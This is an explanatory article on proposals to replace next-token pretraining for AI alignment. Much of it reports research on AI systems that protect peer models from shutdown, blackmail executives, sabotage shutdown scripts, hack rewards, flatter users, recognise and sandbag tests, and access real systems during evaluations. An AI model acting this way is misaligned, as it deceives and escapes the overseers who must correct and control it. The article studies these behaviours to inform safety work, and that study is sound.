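# AI alignment proposals that require replacing next-token pretraining

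## How language models are trained, and what it means to need something else

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Most practical work starts with a language model, a neural network that has already learned from a vast body of text, and trains it further to change how it behaves. Some researchers think that if a system began by learning to predict human writing, nothing developers do afterwards can give it a strong safety guarantee, so they should train something else from the start. The proposed alternatives range from the same networks with a different training objective to machines modelled on the brain.

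### Next-token pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Next-token pretraining scores those probabilities against what the writer actually wrote. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it, and the loss is the average penalty over all N tokens:

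loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the network has the first three words of the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup". It gives "tea" a probability of 0.1, then "into" 0.5, "a" 0.25 and "cup" 0.8. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 2.30, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.15. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the loss. If the adjustment raises the probability of "tea" to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss on this sentence drops to 0.98. Pretraining repeats this step across an enormous amount of text.

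The loss formula has no term for truth, so if most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the network lowers its loss by predicting that mistake.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all stages of training. The text comes from the public web, partners, some users' conversations, professionals who wrote examples of their own work, and the output of OpenAI's earlier models.

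In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes other techniques in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains at this stage, when it is trained as a predictor on a very large corpus. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In the tea example, perplexity is about 3.2, so on average the network is as unsure as if it had to pick among about three equally likely tokens.

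Pretraining is also improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. One company's code is a narrow test, but any replacement for next-token pretraining has to compete with a method that has recently started improving faster.

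### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, a network continues whatever document it is given. If the document is a question, the network may produce four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, on a smaller dataset or with a different objective. In the simplest version, people write good answers to sample questions, and the network trains on those with the same next-token loss as before. Because fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, the network keeps most of what it learned earlier.

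Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a system more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what human raters prefer. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They usually model the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a one-point lead predicts that about 73% of raters would choose A. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without one, training tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

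Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known one or by running tests on software. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer. Those three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, for an average of 0.375. A common method raises the probability of every token in the three successful attempts, in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average, and lowers it for tokens in the other five. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, a faulty step on the way to a right answer gets the same credit as a sound one. A trick that satisfies the checker without solving the problem also gets the same credit as a real solution.

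In pretraining, the text is fixed before training starts and nothing the network outputs can change it, whereas in RL the network trains on its own outputs and their consequences. Several of the proposals depend on this difference.

The leading models of late 2026 go through pretraining and then further stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one network with two levels of safeguards. It describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning to produce an assistant with the values in the company's published constitution. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between outputs, and the card has a section on cheating and lying in the company's RL environments. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".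 OpenAI's announcement of its rival model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Neither company publishes the full recipe, so outsiders largely have to infer how much each stage contributes.

### Bayes' rule

Some of the alternatives aim at a different quantity from the probability of the next token. They want the probability that a statement is true, given all the evidence. Bayes' rule defines it. For a hypothesis H and data D,

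P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is how probable the data is across all the hypotheses. The result, P(H | D), is the posterior.

Suppose the prior probability that it rained in Montreal last night is 0.3. A neighbour says it did. She says so 90% of the time when it has rained, and 20% of the time when it hasn't, because street cleaners leave the pavement wet. The probability that she says it rained is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. If a second neighbour, who is equally reliable and makes her mistakes independently, also says it rained, the probability rises to 0.90. If she only repeats what the first one told her, it stays at 0.66.

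The target is 0.41 for a network that predicts the neighbour's words and 0.66 for one that estimates whether it rained, given what she said. The first network may well work out something like the second number, since an estimate of the weather helps to predict talk about the weather, but the next-token loss never scores it on that number. LawZero, the organisation through which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing his alternative, draws the same contrast in *The Case for Scientist AI*. It points out that a language model's probabilities measure how likely a string of tokens is to continue in a certain way, whereas LawZero's own predictor would take a sentence about rain in Montreal and return the probability that the sentence is true.

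The rain is a latent variable, meaning that it isn't in the data and has to be inferred, here from the neighbour's report. With one latent variable, the calculation fits on one line. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a posterior over complete causal models of the world. Every such model must start with a prior above zero, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly, so they would train a network to approximate it.

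### What a guarantee is

The guarantee these researchers need is a proved bound on the probability of a stated harm, which holds under stated assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept as a guarantee either a proof that a system always meets its safety specification according to a model of the world, or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. They also accept an estimate of such a limit, if the estimate converges as computing power grows.

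Suppose, to take an example from safety engineering, that a self-driving car has two sensors, each of which misses a pedestrian at most once in a thousand times, and that the misses are independent. Multiplying the two rates proves that both sensors miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million times. The multiplication is indisputable, but the independence is not, because fog could blind both sensors at once. Guarantees are typically like this. People argue about whether the assumptions hold instead of how the system behaved last month, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

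Tests give a different kind of evidence. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million miles without an intervention. More miles would increase confidence in the figure, but it would still hold only for roads like the ones in the test. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars, it may no longer apply.

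The evidence about current language models is of this second sort. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and starting helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It found no overtly malicious actions. It also found that the model is among the best it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating is an informed judgement and may be right, but it is not proved from the 0.01% figure.

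### Three ways to break with present training

A researcher who says that alignment needs a different kind of AI may mean several things. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the proposal's safety claim still holds if one starts from a pretrained language model.

A safety argument that assumes a network never learned to imitate people fails if the network starts from a language model's weights. The resulting system might still be useful and fairly honest. Bengio and colleagues take roughly this position about their own design. They say that their predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, but that fine-tuning one with their data and objective could still provide evidence on whether the approach is safer and reasons more accurately.

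In other cases the claim still holds. Suppose a checker allows an action only when it comes with a valid proof of safety. The proof is equally valid whether the action came from a language model, a person or a coin toss. Under such a proposal, developers would have to stop relying on training for safety, which is a lot to ask, but they could keep pretraining. Some cases fall awkwardly in between. For example, a new network could start from random weights but learn from text that a language model wrote or labelled. The question then is whether the older model's errors affect any of the assumptions.

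Changing the pretraining data does not by itself replace next-token pretraining. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The data changes are safety work on pretraining, but the system is still based on predicting the next token.

The smallest change that still replaces next-token pretraining keeps the networks but changes the data and the objective. Bengio's Scientist AI is a predictor trained to estimate what is true, with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could use the same architectures, source data and computing power as a standard language model, but they have not yet shown this by experiment.

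Another approach puts a checked model and a proof around the network, or in place of it. Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do not say how the AI inside it must be trained. But if such a proof isn't feasible for a large pretrained network, the network may have to be replaced.

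The most drastic proposals replace the learning architecture. Brain-like AI would learn roughly as a brain does, with innate drives built in by its designers. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, proposes agents that learn a world model and use it to plan actions that meet objectives set by their designers. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes agents that act to make their observations match what their internal model expects or prefers. Other researchers would use recordings of human brain activity to shape what an AI system learns. Brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a brain in software, without using a language model's weights.

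## The argument that imitation and reward create goals nobody chose

Next-token pretraining works and is getting better, so anyone who wants to replace it needs a strong reason. The main one on offer is that the usual training stages give a system goals that no developer chose. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make this case at length, and Bengio and colleagues restate it in their 2026 paper. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system acquired in training without its designers specifying it. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

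1. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate human writing. People want to survive, protect their friends and sometimes deceive, so a network that imitates them picks up behaviour that serves the same drives.
2. RLHF rewards an answer for its effect on the person rating it. This favours flattery and, in a system clever enough, manipulation.
3. RL on outcomes rewards whatever leads to the result. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any task, so training favours them as subgoals.
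4. Nobody can specify a reward that captures exactly what they want, so RL also favours exploiting the difference.
5. The more capable the system, the better it gets at all of this and the more harm it can do.

Premises 2 to 4 are about what happens after pretraining. A developer who accepted only those could keep next-token pretraining and change the later stages, so the case for replacing pretraining depends mostly on premise 1. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, was surprised that Bengio gave premise 1 so much weight, since companies put enormous effort into making their systems pursue explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both stages, and that one recent finding is hard to explain by reward.

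### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports peer preservation, in which one AI system acts to stop people from shutting down another. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model grades another agent's work, knowing that a score below a threshold will take that agent out of use. The researchers chose work that deserves to fail. In another scenario, a model is told to move files off a server that is about to close, but only files updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights date from 2024, so the model should leave them behind.

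The model only came across a record of its past dealings with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention peer preservation. Yet all eight models protected the other agent in some runs. They inflated marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they expected monitoring, or copied the weights to another server. Rates reached 99% and were higher for agents that had been cooperative.

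Bengio says that a model gains nothing obvious by saving another model, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also suggest imitation as a possible explanation. *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), an article on a Duke University site, lists over-extended safety training as another possible cause, alongside absorbed human loyalty. Developers train models not to cause harm, and a model may count the deletion of a working AI system as harm, in which case the cause would be fine-tuning.

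*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, gives a little evidence about the cause. In most scenarios the models again gave more protection to agents with a good record, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and found no significant difference across four models. So the models don't seem to favour their own kind in the way Bengio's description suggests. Imitation could still be the cause, because people cover for colleagues too, but so could a general reluctance to harm anyone. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical, which looks more like ethical concern applied too broadly than loyalty copied from people.

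The replicators also followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of later training. The combined rate of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3% to 17.5% to 15.1%, but its form changed. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This pattern is consistent with a cause that predates the later stages. However, the first measurement came after an initial round of fine-tuning, because the network that had only been pretrained could not use the tools the test requires. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a network before any safety training with the same network after it, and that comparison is still missing.

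Another result fits poorly with premise 5. In the Qwen 3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, peer preservation was generally less common in larger models, although the decline was uneven.

### Blackmail and fictional AIs

Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment* has led to better evidence about the source of such goals. Researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional organisation, where messages showed that an executive was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 96 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times each, and DeepSeek-R1 79 times.

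The models often reasoned, as premise 3 predicts, that they had to stop the wipe because it would prevent them from achieving their goal. But CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* reports that many models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers tried eight different goals and then no goal at all. An assigned goal therefore can't be the whole explanation for the blackmail.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety data at the time was ordinary chat without tool use. When the model was given an inbox and a threat,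 it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories go.

Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written with blackmail in mind, significantly reduced misbehaviour. Misbehaviour also fell during RL, which is hard to reconcile with reward being the cause. However, the RL in that test used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so rewards for other kinds of task could still have contributed.

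This is probably the best evidence for premise 1, but it supports a slightly different version of it. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned from science fiction how AIs behave, and so was imitating fictional machines more than people. That would be easier to fix, because text about AI is a limited part of the training data, which developers can remove or outweigh, whereas human self-interest appears in almost everything people write.

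Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text directly. They compared networks of 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed in the text about AI in their training data. For one network, they filtered out most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one network) or well (for the other).

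Each network then answered 4,174 two-option questions about what an AI should do in some scenario. The misaligned option was always useful for a wide range of goals, for example because it avoided a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. The questions drawn from textbooks had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would carry over to other situations.

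| Text about AI in the pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the unfiltered network had no strong tendency to misbehave on average. Adding documents about bad AIs increased misbehaviour slightly on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Adding documents about good AIs reduced it by much more, and the effect lasted through fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the network trained with the good documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34%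 for the unfiltered one. The network trained with the bad documents ended up slightly better than the unfiltered one, and nobody has fully explained why.

These small networks chose between two written options, so the percentages measure what they predict an AI would do more than what they would do with real tools. The filtered network was trained on very little text about AI and still picked the misaligned option in 22% to 31% of cases. Human drives reflected in the rest of its training text might explain some of those choices, as might a small network's errors, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

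### Training for approval

Premise 2 has firmer support, at least as far as flattery goes. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes it worse. In the idealised case, training reweights the starting model's answers:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

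Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. β measures how much weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model would agree with it 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. With β = 1, the probability of agreement becomes 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or 54%. With β = 2, it is 76%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise that to 2.7%. So the damage depends on both the raters' bias and how unsure the starting model was, which is partly a result of pretraining.

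Real rewards vary from answer to answer. In general, agreement increases if the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

To see how often reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, sycophancy rose as the number of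 answers grew, and on the others it fell. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

Here reward clearly produced the effect. But on most of the prompts it pushed the model towards correcting the user, and the experiment did not test for manipulation. The formula also does not require a goal in the ordinary sense, since it only makes some answers more likely than others. LawZero says that training a model to please makes it "care" about the consequences of its outputs, and explains in a footnote that a system cares in this sense if those consequences influence its outputs in some way. Premise 2 is hard to deny on that definition, but this leaves open whether a model trained this way will plan to win people's approval.

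Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that does not change pretraining. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example, a penalty of one point restores the 30%. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not tested whether this minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

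### Shutdown and rewards for results

The theoretical case for premises 3 and 4 is simple. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and earns 0.8 points for doing each one honestly, for a total of 80. If it instead takes control of the grader after ten tasks and gives itself the full 1 point for each remaining task, it gets 98, as long as nobody switches it off. Bengio and his co-authors cite a proof that if an agent can tamper with its reward, its optimal strategy is to do so and preserve itself.

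However, the proof concerns a perfect maximiser of reward. Actual RL reinforces behaviour that a model tries during training, so a takeover that never occurs in training is not reinforced. The danger would have to come from a model that learned smaller tricks and generalised from them to a takeover, or that reasoned its way to one.

The best-known experiment on self-preservation as a subgoal is by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. Models worked on a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some sabotaged the shutdown script and went on working. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even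 an attempt to save the work first.

With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs. When the researchers told it in the prompt that a shutdown might come and should be allowed, compliance rose to 84%. When they made clear that this took priority over the maths, compliance was 100%, and it stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the old model and replace it with a newer one. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown over 500 runs. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came only after the maths was finished.

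The threat of replacement should have brought out a survival drive inherited from human writers if one were at work, so this experiment gives premise 1 little support. Its bearing on premise 3 is more contested. A commenter on the post argued that the model had still worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and had only given explicit instructions more weight. Such reasoning applies to almost any task, and the commenter expects it to get stronger as companies do more RL on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that stopping a shutdown because it interferes with the present task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the narrower explanation is enough to account for the results.

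The commenter has a point about future systems, but the experiment can't show that RL created the subgoal. The user had set the maths problems, and any system that tries hard to follow instructions might resist in the same way. Palisade's clarified prompts did not remove all resistance, though the wording matters a great deal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for twelve of the models they tested may well count against widespread resistance. Resistance in some situations is also very different from resistance that would lead to a catastrophe.

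Lu and Bengio classify several incidents from 2026 as reward hacking. In one, a personal agent trying to move its user up a gym waiting list cancelled another customer's reservation. Premise 4 predicts this kind of behaviour, but these incidents had no control group, so nobody knows how the same networks would have behaved without RL on outcomes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning that involves no reward can also make a model misaligned. A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples contain only code, so pretraining is a natural place to look for the source of the other behaviour. One interpretation is that the model learned in pretraining to write as many different characters, and training on insecure code shifts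 it towards a malicious one.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual remedies work. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code diluted with good chat data. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, misaligned answers to standard test questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But with only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

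The trigger does not have to involve programming. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless and poisonous recipes, in which all the poisonous ones were for fish. When 20% of the mixture was poisonous recipes, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

Later training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem. Neither did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts describe the bad behaviour as acceptable to make the model less likely to generalise from it. Prompts similar in form to the training prompts could still trigger the misalignment, even if their meaning was the opposite. Misalignment was less frequent, but still occurred, when the model trained on its own outputs or when the data included reasoning.

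These datasets were made bad on purpose, and real ones are much cleaner. But real data also mixes a little bad material with a lot of good, and a developer who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that most of these models were fine.

### Better data and better reasons

The blackmail and pretraining-data results suggest a reply to Bengio. If the problem comes from the training data, developers can improve the data and keep next-token pretraining. Anthropic is already doing this. Its January 2026 constitution explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier version mostly listed principles. Kutasov and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss to train a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later RL.

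Teaching models reasons also seems to work better than giving them examples alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations very similar to those in their tests. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas, did equally well despite looking nothing like the tests. OpenAI seems to be considering a similar approach. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

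The reply is a good answer to premise 1. Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the good documents only in the last 1% of base training, and that scores on standard tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer could try this on an existing model next month, but could not try a new kind of AI that soon.

It does less to weaken the other premises. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encourage it. Tice and colleagues found that good documents in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. A model that rarely misbehaves on one test may still misbehave on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which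 had broader training. Although Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action.

Replacing pretraining alone would not fix the problem in premise 4 either. Any system that learns from a flawed reward has the same incentive to exploit it, whatever it learned from first. That's why Bengio wants to remove both imitation and this kind of reward from the predictor's training.

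He also claims less than the argument's premises might suggest. In the interview he describes the companies' fixes as a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing, but he grants that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that current approaches will fail. That uncertainty doesn't reassure him, because he considers even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong unacceptable, and he sees no strong assurance that more monitoring or alignment training will solve the problem.

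## The argument that testing and fine-tuning cannot give a guarantee

Even if a developer improved its data, taught its model good reasons for behaving well, and eliminated misbehaviour on every test it had, Bengio would still want to know what the model would do on inputs nobody had tried. That question matters just as much whether bad behaviour comes from human drives, science fiction or reward, so it applies even if his account of the causes is wrong.

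### What a clean record proves

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To put an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, statisticians find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 10,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, but not lower ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, just as the self-driving car needed three million miles. A model that answers 100 million requests a day could pass all 10,000 trials and still fail about 30,000 times a day.

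Applying Bayes' rule to the same data doesn't provide more information. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model fails once in 100,000 requests or once in 10 million. The model would pass all of 10,000 trials about 90% of the time at the higher failure rate and 99.9% of the time at the lower one. Passing them all therefore raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 52%. A developer who is much more confident than that must have reasons other than the tests.

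The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests that the model will get in use. A thousand rewordings of one question give far less evidence than a thousand different questions. If the developer trains the model on a failure that testers found, and the testers then run the same questions again, a pass means little. The mix of requests also changes after release, because some users look for requests that make the model fail.

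Even a perfect sample of requests only measures a model's average behaviour. If a phrase that sets off harmful behaviour turns up in one request in ten million, ten thousand random requests will miss it 99.9% of the time, but anyone who knows the phrase can use it whenever they like. The model that gave misaligned answers about fishing trips but not about road trips is a milder, real case. Testers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. A proof can cover all of them at once, which is why guaranteed safe AI relies on a verifier instead of a sample.

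### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound assumes that the model treats a trial like any other request. A similar assumption failed in car emissions testing. In 2015, US authorities revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more laboratory tests would not have revealed.

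Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean trials show how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no upper bound.

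Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, and found that models represent test and deployment prompts differently without having been explicitly trained to. It also suggests that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same distinction in all six models it examined. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, its probes scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

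That signal is real, but it doesn't prove that the models act on it. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, and a network that represents writing style will represent that difference whether or not it also represents being tested. Evaluation awareness also appears to grow with model size, which is more worrying.

Developers more often measure what models write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model remarks that it seems to be in a test, on safety tests and on real traffic. The two rates were similar except on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test and not mention it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is less reassuring. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes its awareness of being tested as much higher than before, with mixed evidence on how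 much this affects the results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This awareness matters for tests of ability as well as conduct. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag," on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or to improve its chances of release.

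Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. But a model can be wrong about whether its actions have consequences. In four cybersecurity evaluations, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them online, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

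Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes how hard the cases were to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three. The company found the fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, because the original search had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The larger scan is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it could also have missed some, as the first search did.

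### Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base

A developer might hope to get a bound from training instead. If the base model imitates people, and people would never do some terrible thing, then fine-tuning that keeps the model close enough to its base should keep the terrible thing out. Developers do use such a constraint in RL. They measure the distance by the KL divergence:

KL(new || base) = Σ new(x) × log(new(x) / base(x))

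The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the new model always gives one output that the base model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the new model can produce an output to which the base model gave zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

The sycophancy formula assumed a penalty of this kind. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula gives the exact optimum when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty.

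Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the weak point is that the base model only approximates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model that imitates them gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The usual measure of the imitator's error, KL(people || imitator), is then only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is zero nats from it. Yet KL(agent || people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what people never do, so keeping an agent close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to people.

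Cohen and colleagues prove that better imitation cannot fully solve the problem, because even an ideal Bayesian imitator leaves a gap. Their imitator assigns a prior probability to every computer program that could describe how people act, with shorter programs getting higher priors, and updates on what people have done. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until some event E happens and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The longer program starts with a lower prior, but until E happens no data can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

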